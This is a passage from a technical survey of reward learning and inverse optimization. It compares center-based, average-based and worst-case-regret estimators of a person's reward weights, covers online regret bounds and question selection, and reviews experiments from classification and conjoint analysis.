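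The result still holds if the feasible set also contains every weighted average of r and r′. None of these averages makes action 3 the only best action. The closest is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is both the Euclidean center and the centroid. It makes all three actions tie, so its planning loss is still 1.

### What randomizing changes

The last step depends on how the system breaks ties. If a system acting on (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) takes action 3, its worst-case regret is only 0.5. Flipping a coin between actions 1 and 2 gives the same worst-case expected regret. No mixture of actions does better, because the expected regrets under r and r′ always sum to 1 in this example, so one of them must be at least 0.5.

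If the reward of action 3 is lowered to 0.45 under both reward functions, and the feasible set again includes all their averages, the center and the centroid are both (0.5, 0.5, 0.45). A system that acts on either therefore takes action 1 or action 2.

| Choice | Worst regret | Average regret, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 or action 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Action 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Coin flip between actions 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

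Without randomizing, the system has to give up some average performance to limit the worst case. The coin flip has the best figure in both columns. It is also optimal under the estimate (0.5, 0.5, 0.45), but so are actions 1 and 2 by themselves, so the estimate alone gives no reason to prefer the coin flip.

More generally, if the feasible set is closed and bounded and the system may randomize, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that any policy minimizing the worst-case expected regret is optimal for the mean of some prior over the feasible set. When the set is convex, that mean is also in the set, so the observer can choose it as the reward function, but still has to specify how to break ties between policies that are optimal for it.

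Mixing two actions equally can be worse than always taking one of them. In another example, Lazzati and Metelli consider the reward functions (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0) for a small Δ, and recommend mixing actions 1 and 2 equally. That mixture loses 0.5 under (1, 0, 0), whereas always taking action 1 never loses more than Δ. The mixture that minimizes the worst expected regret takes action 2 with probability Δ/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1, that probability is about 9%, and the worst expected regret is 0.091, only slightly less than the 0.1 from always taking action 1.

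For the bundle and the reference good, the best mixture takes the bundle with probability 1 − s and has a worst expected regret of s(1 − s). Mixing lowers the worst regret from 0.5 to 0.25 at s = 0.5, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 at s = 0.9. These figures are averages over the random choice, so a person who chooses once gets only one option and may bear that option's full regret.

### A guarantee for decisions nobody has seen yet

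Sometimes the observer has to commit to an estimate before anyone knows what it will be used for. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, prove a regret guarantee for this situation. Their expert minimizes a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost of each option is the inner product of its known feature vector and an unknown cost vector c* of length 1. The observer knows the set C of unit vectors consistent with the expert's past choices.

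Let ĉ be the circumcenter of C (the Chebyshev center by angle), scaled to length 1. Besbes and colleagues call the largest angle between ĉ and any member of C the uncertainty angle, α. They prove that if the system makes a new decision as if ĉ were the true cost vector, its regret is at most sin α when α is below 90°, and at most 1 otherwise.

To see where the sine comes from, let θ be the angle between ĉ and the true cost vector. Let δ be the features of the option the system chose minus those of the best option, and assume that δ has a length of at most 1. The system chose its option because it costs no more under ĉ, so δ·ĉ ≤ 0. The regret is δ·c*. Split the true vector into a part along ĉ and a part along a perpendicular unit vector u:

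c* = cos θ·ĉ + sin θ·u.

Then

regret = cos θ·(δ·ĉ) + sin θ·(δ·u) ≤ sin θ.

If θ is below 90°, the first term can't be positive and δ·u can't exceed 1, so the regret is at most sin θ. It reaches sin θ when δ = u, where the two options are tied under ĉ and the system picks the wrong one. If θ is 90° or more, δ can equal c*, which gives a regret of 1. Because the sine increases up to 90°, the circumcenter minimizes this bound over all of C by minimizing the largest angle.

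Besbes and colleagues also show that no better guarantee is possible from the angle alone. Let C contain every unit vector within an angle α of some axis, and offer two options whose features differ by a unit vector perpendicular to that axis. One member of C makes the first option better by sin α, and its mirror image makes the second better by sin α. Whichever option the system picks, its regret could be sin α. This argument assumes that the system doesn't randomize. Choosing by coin flip would halve the expected regret in this case.

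The theorem also requires that the features be known and that the cost be linear in them. The difference between any two options' feature vectors must have length at most 1. If the cost vector is longer than 1, regret grows in proportion to its length. The expert must have made every past choice without error, and the guarantee covers a single later decision, not repeated use while the observer is still learning.

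In the triangle, with the weight of the reference good as a third coordinate, the circumcenter is (0.414, 0.414, 1). The uncertainty angle is 30.4°, and its sine is 0.505. A system that acts on this estimate values the bundle at 0.828, so it avoids the Euclidean center's mistake at s = 0.9. At s = 0.8 it still chooses the bundle and risks a regret of 0.8, while choosing the reference good would risk 0.2. This is consistent with the theorem, because the features of the two options differ by a vector of length 1.62, and 0.8/1.62 is 0.49, just under the limit of 0.505.

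A system that is given the options before it decides can therefore do better than one that commits to the circumcenter. If there are only two options, it can compute the worst regret of each and choose the one with the smaller worst regret. That regret is at most the average of the two, which is at most half the distance between two unit vectors in C. This gives a bound of sin(φ/2), where φ is the largest angle between two members of C.

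In the triangle, φ is 60°, so the guarantee is 0.5, only slightly better than 0.505. The improvement is larger when the observer knows only that each of 25 costs is non-negative. The circumcenter then sets all 25 costs equal, and its worst regret is 0.98. The largest angle between two candidates is 90°, so a system that sees the two options before choosing a reward function has a regret of at most 0.71.

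### Choosing a policy directly

Several methods skip the reward estimate and search for a policy with a good worst case. They differ in what they compare that policy with.

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, compared it with the expert. They treat the problem as a game in which the system picks a policy π, an opponent picks the reward function, and the system's score is how much more return it gets than the expert:

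maximize over π the minimum over r of J(π; r) − J(πE; r).

The reward function is a weighted sum of known features, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In each round, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. After the last round, it picks one round's policy at random and follows it. With k features, the number of rounds grows like ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm.

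Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert's average features, so the system performs badly if the expert does. Syed and Schapire's algorithm guarantees a return no worse than the expert's, up to a small error, and sometimes a better one. It guarantees an improvement only if the expert is suboptimal under every allowed set of weights. For example, if every feature is known to be desirable and some policy collects more of each than the expert does, the system can safely choose that policy over the expert's.

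Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, make no comparison at all. They maximize the lowest return that a policy could have under any reward function consistent with the expert, who may fall short of the optimum by up to a known amount. This criterion is maximin return:

maximize over π the minimum over r in F of J(π; r).

They give one algorithm that solves the problem exactly in polynomial time and a faster one whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Both need only a method for finding the best policy for a known reward function. The expert and the system can be in different environments, as long as the features are the same.

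Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compare the policy with the best one for each reward function, which gives minimax regret:

minimize over π the maximum over r in F of Jmax(r) − J(π; r).

An example from Huang and colleagues shows that these criteria can conflict. There are two possible reward functions. The expert's policy earns 100 under one and 70 under the other, and the only alternative policy earns 90 under both. The expert is allowed to fall short of the best policy by up to 25, so both reward functions fit the expert's behavior.

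| Criterion | Worst case, expert's policy | Worst case, alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the expert | 0 | −10 | Expert's policy |
| Return | 70 | 90 | Alternative |
| Regret | 20 | 10 | Alternative |

Minimax regret is the hardest of the three to compute. For a fixed policy, regret is convex in the reward function, so maximizing it is hard for the same reason as finding the farthest point of a feasible set. Regan and Boutilier alternate between a linear program, which finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, and an integer program, which finds the reward function in F for which this policy has the most regret. They add that reward function to the list and repeat, stopping when the new one gives the policy no more regret than those already on the list.

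The exact version is practical only for small tasks, so Regan and Boutilier also relax the integer program by letting its yes-or-no variables take fractional values. In random tasks, this changed the computed minimax regret by well under 10% on average. But the relaxed answer may be lower than the true worst-case regret, so it isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

### Maximin return and minimax regret

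Maximizing worst-case return and minimizing worst-case regret lead to the same choice in Huang and colleagues' example, but they can lead to different ones. In the triangle, the bundle may be worth nothing, while s units of the reference good are always worth s. A system that maximizes its worst-case return therefore takes the reference good for every s above 0. At s = 0.01, it gives up a bundle that may be worth 1 for a certain 0.01. A system that minimizes its worst-case regret takes the bundle, because choosing the reference good could lose 0.99 and choosing the bundle could lose at most 0.01.

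Maximin return also depends on which outcome we assign a value of zero. Suppose we measure each outcome relative to the bundle instead of relative to having nothing. The bundle is then always worth 0, and the reference good is worth s − (w1 + w2), which may be as low as s − 1. The system now takes the bundle for every s below 1, even though the person's preferences between the two options haven't changed.

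A person's choices can't determine the zero point for returns, because potential shaping shifts the returns of all policies from the same start by the same amount. Regret is the difference between two returns under one reward function, so the shift cancels. This is a strong reason to prefer regret when the person's choices are the only evidence. Maximin return makes more sense when the absolute value of some outcome, such as a crash or bankruptcy, is meaningful.

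Huang and colleagues' experiments show the caution that maximin return produces. In one, an expert moved through a small grid with four types of terrain, and the system then had to cross a larger grid that also contained a fifth. The system avoided the unknown terrain completely and otherwise favored the same terrain as the expert. In another, the system balanced a pole on a moving cart with an unfamiliar block on each side. When it had policies only from an expert who had dealt with the left block, it stayed in a narrow range and avoided both blocks. When it also had policies from an expert who had passed over the right block, it moved more freely to the right. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much reward the system gave up by avoiding things that might have been harmless.

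Minimax regret has a weakness of its own, since adding an option that the system doesn't take can change its choice. At s = 0.6, the bundle's worst regret is 0.6 and the reference good's is 0.4, so the system takes the reference good. Now add the option of getting three bundles in exchange for 1.4 units of the reference good. If the bundle is worth 1, this option is worth 1.6, which raises the reference good's worst regret to 1. The single bundle's worst regret stays at 0.6, and the new option's is 2, so the system switches to the single bundle. Maximin return and the posterior mean both rank the original two options the same way whatever else is available. Regan and Boutilier mention that the statistician Leonard Savage, who originally suggested minimax regret, didn't endorse it.

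They compared minimax regret with maximin return in 20 random tasks with 10 states and 5 actions. A simulated user with a true reward function answered questions about whether a particular reward was above some level, and the system computed a new policy after each answer. The minimax regret policies lost much less of the user's true reward than the maximin policies.

The same experiment shows that a system can find a good policy while knowing little about most of the rewards. One strategy was to always ask about the reward with the widest range of possible values, which cut the total width of the ranges to 15.6% of its initial value. The other strategy gave priority to rewards that would often be collected by the current policy or by the policy against which its regret is largest. It left 67.8% of the total width, yet it reduced regret faster and found a provably optimal policy after fewer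 than 100 questions on average.

In a larger task, where a system assigned computing resources to two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. The simulated users in these tests never made mistakes, and each reward had its own independent range, so the feasible set was a box whose center and centroid coincide. Regan and Boutilier didn't test a policy planned on that midpoint, so their results support minimax regret over maximin return but don't show whether it is better than acting on the center or the mean.

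## Which estimate helps when learning continues

A system that makes many recommendations can learn from its mistakes. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a navigation service that suggests a route and then sees which route the driver takes. The service never learns how much worse its suggestion was. It aims to keep total regret small over all rounds, so a mistake does less harm if it rules out many reward functions.

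Suppose the system uses the weights ŵ to recommend one option, but the person picks another. Let δ be the features of the person's choice minus those of the recommendation. The recommendation scores at least as high under ŵ, so ŵ·δ ≤ 0. The person preferred their own choice, so the true weights satisfy w·δ ≥ 0. The person's choice therefore rules out all weights on one side of a hyperplane through ŵ, and possibly more. The fraction of the feasible set this removes depends on where ŵ lies in the set.

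### Cuts through the centroid and through the center

Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. The exact minimum in n dimensions is (n/(n + 1))ⁿ, which is 4/9 for n = 2 and falls toward 1/e as n grows. If a system acts on the centroid, each mistake therefore removes at least about 37% of the remaining feasible set, and after ten mistakes at most about 1% of the original set is left.

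The Chebyshev center offers no such protection because it may lie on the boundary. In the triangle of possible weights, the center (0.5, 0.5) lies on the edge w1 + w2 = 1. Suppose the true weights are (0.2, 0.2), and the system repeatedly chooses between s units of the reference good and a bundle of one unit of each feature. Let s start just below 1 and fall slowly toward 0.9. Under the center's weights, the bundle is worth 1, so the system takes it, while the person would have taken the reference good. The system learns only that w1 + w2 ≤ s, which removes a thin strip from the triangle. The new center lies on the new edge, so the system makes the same mistake in the next round. Each mistake loses at least 0.5, but all the mistakes together remove at most 19% of the triangle's original area.

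A system that uses the centroid as its estimate values the bundle at 0.667 and gets all these choices right. Any offer it got wrong would remove at least 4/9 of the triangle's area.

Besbes and colleagues prove that the circumcenter, the Chebyshev center by angle, can fail in the same way. Although it has the best guarantee for a single decision, it can be among the worst policies when decisions repeat. In their example, the circumcenter lies on the boundary of the feasible set, 45° from the most distant candidates. The system can act or do nothing, and acting looks barely better under the circumcenter but is clearly worse under the true costs. The expert's choice to do nothing removes almost no candidates. An opponent can repeat small variations of this decision to make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

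A small feasible set doesn't ensure a small regret either, because a set with little volume may still be long in one direction, and the next decision may depend on that direction. Gollapudi and colleagues show that if a system always acts on the centroid, its total regret stays bounded however many rounds it plays. Their bound is exp(O(d log d)) for d unknown weights, where O(·) leaves out constant factors, and they leave open whether the true total is much smaller.

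A small change gives a more useful bound. If the system will act for T rounds, it enlarges the feasible set to include every point within 1/T of it, then uses the centroid of the enlarged set. When the feasible set is wider than roughly d/T in the direction of the cut, a mistake removes at least 10% of the enlarged set's volume. The enlarged set always contains a ball of radius 1/T, so this can happen only O(d log T) times. In the remaining rounds, the feasible set is narrower than this, so each mistake adds at most about d/T to the regret, or about d in total. The total regret is therefore O(d log T).

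### Repairing the circumcenter policy

Besbes and colleagues keep the circumcenter but compute it for a larger and simpler set. Suppose first that every candidate lies within some angle α < 90° of a common axis. Their algorithm encloses the candidates in a circular cone and then repeats these steps:

1. Act on the axis of the cone, which is its circumcenter.
2. Observe the expert's choice and compute the difference in features between it and the system's choice, scaled to length 1.
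3. If the cone is narrow in the direction of this difference, keep the cone as it is. The regret in this round is at most a small tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, cut the cone through its axis, keep the half that agrees with the expert, and enclose that half in a new cone with an elliptical cross-section.
5. Compute the new cone's axis, which generally doesn't pass through the center of the new ellipse.

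The axis is always inside the cone, so an opponent can no longer cause a large regret without revealing information. Enclosing half of an ellipsoid in a new ellipsoid reduces the volume but can increase the length in some directions, and a long, thin cone contains candidates at a large angle from its axis. Step 3 prevents this by updating only when the mistake could have been substantial. With ε = d/T, the skipped rounds add at most d to the total regret, which is O(d² ln(T tan α)) unless α is already tiny.

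If the candidates don't fit into such a cone, the algorithm works in a subspace. It starts with the direction revealed by the first mistake. When a later difference points far enough outside the current subspace, the algorithm adds that direction and builds a new cone, which happens at most d times. Inside the subspace, it cuts slightly to one side of the axis so that the projection can't remove the true costs. This version has regret O(d⁴ ln T) for any initial set.

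An elliptical cone is symmetric about its axis, so the axis is also the average direction under a uniform prior on the cone. The repair works by replacing the feasible set with a cone whose center and mean are the same, so its success isn't evidence that the center is a better estimate than the mean.

In simulations, a shopper with a limited budget chose among 10 goods over 1,000 rounds, or among 25 goods over 5,000. Averaged over 50 runs, the cone algorithm had lower total regret than two standard online learning methods, gradient descent and exponential weights. The subspace version also beat gradient descent in a test where the shopper could dislike some features. Besbes and colleagues did not compare their algorithms with the plain circumcenter or a centroid method. They also drew the offers at random, which is an easier setting than one where an opponent chooses them.

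### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a system that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. In each task, the person's reward function is the sum of a known part specific to that task and an unknown part that stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, the known part might reward parallel parking, and the unknown part might penalize boxing in the neighboring cars. The system proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the system has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates an optimal policy.

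Their algorithm chooses actions using the center of the smallest-volume ellipsoid that encloses the candidates. After a mistake, it cuts the ellipsoid through the center and fits a new one around the remaining half. For the triangle, the first estimate would be the centroid, but after that the algorithm tracks only the ellipsoid, not the exact feasible set.

Every mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d + 1))). A mistake never rules out a candidate within ε/2 of the truth in every coordinate, so the volume can't shrink forever. Amin and colleagues conclude that the system makes O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes for any sequence of tasks. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than some constant times d log(1/ε) mistakes.

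Acting on the centroid of the exact feasible set closes most of this gap. By Grünbaum's theorem, each mistake then removes at least 37% of the volume, and the rest of the proof still works. For weights between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most d·ln(4/ε)/0.46, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. With 10 weights and ε = 0.1, the guarantee is about 80 mistakes, compared with about 1,060 for the ellipsoid. However, the centroid is harder to compute. It usually requires sampling when the set has many sides, whereas a formula gives the new ellipsoid.

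### Bounds that don't grow with time

Under a bound like d log T, the average loss per round goes to zero, but the total can grow without limit. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a medical resident who recommends treatments and then sees what the attending physician chooses. A bound that doesn't depend on T limits the total harm over the resident's career.

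*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives a lower bound of order √d on expected total loss when the weights and the options are vectors of length at most 1. Suppose an opponent sets each weight to 1/√d or −1/√d at random. In round i, the system must choose between plus and minus one unit of feature i. The system has learned nothing about this weight from earlier rounds, so it is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d when it is. Over d rounds, its expected loss is √d.

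In February 2026, *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* listed a finite regret bound polynomial in d as an open problem for general sets of options. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* achieved O(d) that August, with an algorithm that chooses by weighted vote and has no single reward estimate. Cai and colleagues then matched this bound with a fast algorithm that acts on a reward estimate. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found their main result from an initial prompt.

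*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proves an O(√d) regret bound for a randomized method that is very slow and again has no single estimate. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, October 2026) achieves the same order with a deterministic, polynomial-time algorithm that fixes its reward estimate before it receives the options. With 25 features, this algorithm's bound on total regret is about 64, compared with about 520 for Cai and colleagues' method, and no method can guarantee less than 5. Receiving the options first can help with a single decision, but over many rounds it can improve the best possible guarantee by at most a constant factor.

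The algorithms of Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues don't keep a feasible set, so they compute neither its center nor its centroid. They store a current estimate p and a matrix H that records which directions past corrections have covered. If v is the direction from the recommended option to the person's choice, the basic update is

p ← p + α·H⁻¹v,

where α is a fixed step size. The estimate moves far in directions that are new and only a little in those that earlier corrections covered. Gupta and colleagues also delete an old correction from H once the estimate has moved far from where the algorithm recorded it, since otherwise old corrections would keep slowing the estimate down. The update resembles that of a Gaussian posterior mean, with H as the inverse covariance, but they designed it to limit worst-case regret and not to represent beliefs.

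These guarantees can hold even if the estimate never approaches the true weights. A learner with finite total regret can also make infinitely many mistakes, as long as they shrink fast enough. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves that the number of mistakes is finite too when bounded whole numbers describe the options and there is always a single best option. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) gives a regret bound for learning from people who sometimes choose badly. The bound grows with the square root of the total amount by which their choices fall short of the best ones.

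### Choosing what to ask

A system that can choose its own questions learns much faster. Amin and colleagues show this with tasks in which the person can either stay in a state or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The system adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the person's decision shows whether their own reward for that state is above or below a threshold. One demonstrated policy gives this information for every state at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are therefore enough to find all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. The feasible set remains a box, so its center and centroid are the same.

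Usually the system has to choose among questions that each give only partial information about the reward function. One common rule picks the question expected to remove the most volume from the feasible set, and another picks the one expected to most reduce uncertainty, measured by entropy. With a uniform prior and error-free answers, the best question under both rules is one that splits the feasible set's volume in half. An observer concerned with the worst case might instead ask the question that guarantees the smallest radius for the remaining set.

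Two questions in the triangle show how these rules differ. The last column gives the smallest worst-case regret the system can guarantee without randomizing if it must later choose between the bundle and half a unit of the reference good.

| Question | Area left | Radius, worst answer | Regret, worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| One unit of feature 1 or one unit of feature 2? | half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
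| The bundle or 0.707 units of the reference good? | half | 0.707 | 0.207 |

The two questions score equally on volume and entropy. The first scores better on radius, but its answer gives no information about the range of w1 + w2, the only quantity that matters for the later choice.

The radius can also fail to rank questions. In the earlier example with 50 features, the first 49 comparisons leave it unchanged, so a system that looks only one question ahead can't use it to choose among them. Volume still works here, but it can mislead when answers are noisy. If someone compares an option with itself, either answer halves the likelihood of every reward function. When volume is measured by the unnormalized posterior, this removes half of it, even though the answer contains no information.

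In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) choose questions by their effect on behavior. They look for two plausible sets of weights for which acting on one would turn out worst if the other were true, and ask the person to compare the two resulting paths. In a driving simulation with 3,000 random sets of weights, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values. This happened because many different weights produced nearly the same path, so learning to tell those weights apart wouldn't improve the driving.

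In simulations by Wilde and colleagues, this method learned good behavior with fewer questions than an entropy-based method. The questions were also easier to answer, because the two paths in each question differed more in cost to the user. But the method measures regret as a ratio of costs, so adding the same constant to the cost of every path could change which question the system asks. After the last question, the system drives according to the posterior mean of the weights, although it chose its questions by a criterion close to the worst case.

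## Experiments that compare centers, averages and worst cases

No published experiment appears to compare the Chebyshev center with the posterior mean of the same set of reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli compared their robust prediction with an arbitrary pick from the feasible set and, in their centroid paper, the centroid with imitation. They did not test their centroid formulas against Bayesian samplers because they considered the comparison unfair, since a sampler can only approximate what the formulas give exactly.

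Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) compared kinds of feedback in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They drew 50 true reward functions and tracked the feasible set over ten rounds of feedback, recording its volume and diameter and the largest and average regret from acting on its members in new environments. Demonstrations and comparisons together did better on all four measures than demonstrations alone, and needed fewer rounds than comparisons alone. Their setup had most of what an experiment on centers, averages and worst cases needs, but they didn't record the regret from acting on any particular center.

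Some papers, such as *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (2015), use "Chebyshev center" to mean the incenter, so the literature looks larger than it is.

In a simulation, the designer's choices largely determine which estimator does best. If the designer draws the true reward function from the prior used to compute the posterior mean, the mean is certain to have the smallest expected squared error. Similarly, no estimate can beat the Chebyshev center when the designer reports the largest error over the feasible set. An experiment adds to what the mathematics already shows when the true reward function comes from somewhere else, such as a real person, or when the estimators rest on wrong assumptions or rough approximations. The related experiments below meet this condition to different degrees.

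### Incenter against circumcenter

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues tested the circumcenter, which is the Chebyshev center when distance is measured by angle, against several other estimators in inverse optimization. Their simulated expert chooses the subset of six items with the lowest total cost, subject to four random constraints. They drew ten true cost vectors, with each cost uniform between 0 and 1. They fitted each estimator to up to 100 of the expert's choices, then used it to predict the expert's choices in new problems.

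They measured the distance between the estimated and true cost vectors, the difference between the predicted and actual choices, and the extra cost of the predicted choices. The same three estimators clearly did best on every measure and differed little from one another.

| Estimator | Among the best three | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Any consistent cost vector | no | 69 |
| Incenter | yes | 98 |
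| Circumcenter | no | 1,323 |
| Incenter with an ellipsoid | yes | 915 |
| Circumcenter with an ellipsoid | yes | 1,345 |
| Older cutting-plane algorithm | no | 206 |
| Fit to the observed decisions | no | 236 |

The circumcenter's result is weak evidence against worst-case estimation, because the test drew cost vectors uniformly and averaged the results, which favors estimates with a low average error. The published plots also show the spread over the ten cost vectors, but not the worst case over a feasible set, which the circumcenter is meant to limit. If Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues had included an average of the candidates, the design would have favored it. They scaled all vectors to the same length, so the estimate with the smallest expected squared distance is the mean of the candidates' directions, scaled to that length.

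The ellipsoidal circumcenter is the center of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the candidates. Using an ellipsoid instead of a ball was enough to make it perform as well as the incenter. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that the three best estimators do well because they all lie inside the feasible set, whereas the circumcenter can lie on its boundary. That fits the triangle of possible weights, where the Chebyshev center is on an edge and the center of the smallest enclosing ellipse is the centroid. The shape of the enclosing body may therefore matter more here than the decision to guard against the worst case.

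In a second test, the expert made six yes-or-no decisions and set six quantities anywhere from 0 to 1. A relaxed version of the incenter again beat the circumcenter on all three measures. It took 694 seconds, while the circumcenter took 5,954.

In the third test, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the true costs each time the expert chose, so most likely no single cost vector fit all the choices. The relaxed incenter and its ellipsoidal version did best. The circumcenter could not be used because an empty feasible set has no center. A posterior mean would still have existed under a behavior model that allows for mistakes, but the researchers didn't compute one.

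They also applied the relaxed incenter to medical records from 198 breast cancer patients, 47 of whom had a recurrence. They treated each patient's outcome as if an expert had chosen it, and learned a cost function that predicts whether the cancer returns and after how many months. Over 20 random splits of the data, the predictions were off by 27.33 months on average and wrong about recurrence in 21% of cases. Two standard machine learning methods, used together, had errors of 27.44 months and 21.25%. Always predicting no recurrence would be wrong for about 24% of the patients, so neither approach predicted recurrence much better than that. The records contain outcomes, not doctors' decisions, so this test is weak evidence of how well the method infers what someone wants.

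### Center of mass against inscribed ball

Experiments in classification do include the average. A linear classifier computes a score w·x for an input x and assigns one of two labels according to the score's sign. Each labeled training example therefore puts a linear constraint on the weights w, just as a choice between two options constrains reward weights. The weights that label every training example correctly form the "version space", which corresponds to a feasible set.

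A support vector machine picks the weights with the largest margin. If all inputs have the same length, these weights are the center of the largest ball that fits inside the version space. In *Bayes Point Machines* (2001), Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell proposed using the center of mass instead, which is the posterior mean under a uniform prior, scaled to length 1. To find it, they simulated a billiard ball bouncing around inside the version space and averaged its positions.

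They compared the two methods on seven standard datasets, splitting each one at random 100 times into 60% training and 40% test data.

| Dataset | Error, inscribed ball | Error, center of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Thyroid | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 33.1% | 32.0% |
| Waveform | 13.0% | 12.1% |
| Banana | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| Sonar | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Ionosphere | 11.9% | 11.5% |

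The center of mass had the lower error on six of the seven datasets. I give this result more weight than the simulations in inverse optimization because five of the datasets (all but waveform and banana) come from real measurements, so their correct labels don't come from the prior used to compute the average. Herbrich and colleagues also used the kernel setting that worked best for support vector machines. They caution that the 100 splits reuse the same data, so their significance tests are only a rough guide.

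The theoretical case for the average is weaker in classification than in reward learning, where acting on the posterior mean minimizes expected regret exactly. A classification is either right or wrong, and the best prediction is a vote among all the consistent classifiers, each counted in proportion to its probability. In general, no single set of weights reproduces that vote. Herbrich and colleagues prove that the center of mass comes close to the best single classifier, but their proof assumes normally distributed inputs.

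In two artificial examples, each with ten training points in three dimensions, the choice mattered much more when the version space was lopsided. With a regularly shaped version space, the two error rates were 6.1% and 6.0%. With a long, lopsided one, the error was 15.1% for the inscribed ball and 8.0% for the center of mass. Herbrich and colleagues present these as illustrations, not typical cases. Earlier work in statistical physics had found a smaller gap than in the lopsided example for large amounts of random data. With ζ training examples per weight, the error is about 0.44/ζ for the center of mass and 0.50/ζ for the support vector machine, or 4.4% and 5.0% at ζ = 10.

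The advantage shrank when the methods could tolerate training errors. Herbrich and colleagues allowed for errors by adding a constant to the similarity of each training example with itself. This makes the examples closer to perpendicular to one another and the version space more regular, so the center of the inscribed ball moves toward the center of mass. A support vector machine with a well-chosen constant did about as well as the center of mass, or slightly worse.

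On handwritten digits, the average had no advantage over support vector machines. Its error was 1.46% against their 1.4% on a set with 60,000 training images, and 4.73% against their 4.6% on a smaller set. Because the billiard method is slow on large datasets, Herbrich and colleagues averaged just ten consistent classifiers for each digit, and such a rough average can lose the benefit that the exact one would have had.

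They also note that neither point stays the same under a general change of coordinates. In the triangle, the centroid didn't depend on how a designer described the features. It does when every weight vector must have length 1, because stretching the coordinates changes which vectors have that length.

Together, these results and those from inverse optimization don't justify ranking the centroid above the incenter and the incenter above the circumcenter, because the tasks and measures differ. Both sets of experiments measured average performance, not the largest possible error, so we can't infer from them how much larger an observer's worst-case error could be when using the average.

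### Estimating what consumers want

Conjoint analysis, a method in market research, addresses a problem very close to reward learning. People choose among products that differ in several features, and the researcher infers how much each person values each feature. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2003) compared an estimate from the feasible set with a Bayesian one.

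Their first estimate is the analytic center. Each choice gives an inequality, and the analytic center is the point where the product of the slacks in all the inequalities is largest. In the triangle, that means maximizing

w1·w2·(1 − w1 − w2),

which gives (1/3, 1/3), the same point as the centroid. But the two can come apart. If the person repeats the third choice and the researcher counts it twice, the last factor is squared and the analytic center moves to (1/4, 1/4). The feasible set hasn't changed, so the Chebyshev center and the centroid stay where they were.

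The other estimate comes from hierarchical Bayes, which assumes each person's weights are drawn from a shared distribution and learns that distribution from everyone's answers. Toubia and colleagues report that hierarchical Bayes performed well in all the conditions they simulated. The analytic center showed promise when people differed greatly.

A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose a weight varies across the population with variance τ², and one person's answers alone give an estimate with error variance 1. Optimally combining those answers with the population distribution lowers the error variance to τ²/(1 + τ²). This is 0.2 when people are similar (τ² = 0.25) but 0.8 when they differ a lot (τ² = 4). A method that ignores other people therefore loses little accuracy when people differ a lot.

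Hierarchical Bayes therefore had information that the analytic center lacked. This makes the comparison a limited test of averages against centers, but it supports using an average when a prior can be learned from many similar people. The same paper reports a survey of 354 people about executive education programs, each described by eight features. A university used the results to revise its programs. No one knows the respondents' true weights, so the survey can't show which estimate was closer to them.

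*Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, by Toubia, Simester and colleagues, describes a related method that also estimates weights with the analytic center. The method is designed to give accurate estimates after few questions, even when there are many weights. It adapts each question to the person's earlier answers so that the feasible set shrinks quickly.

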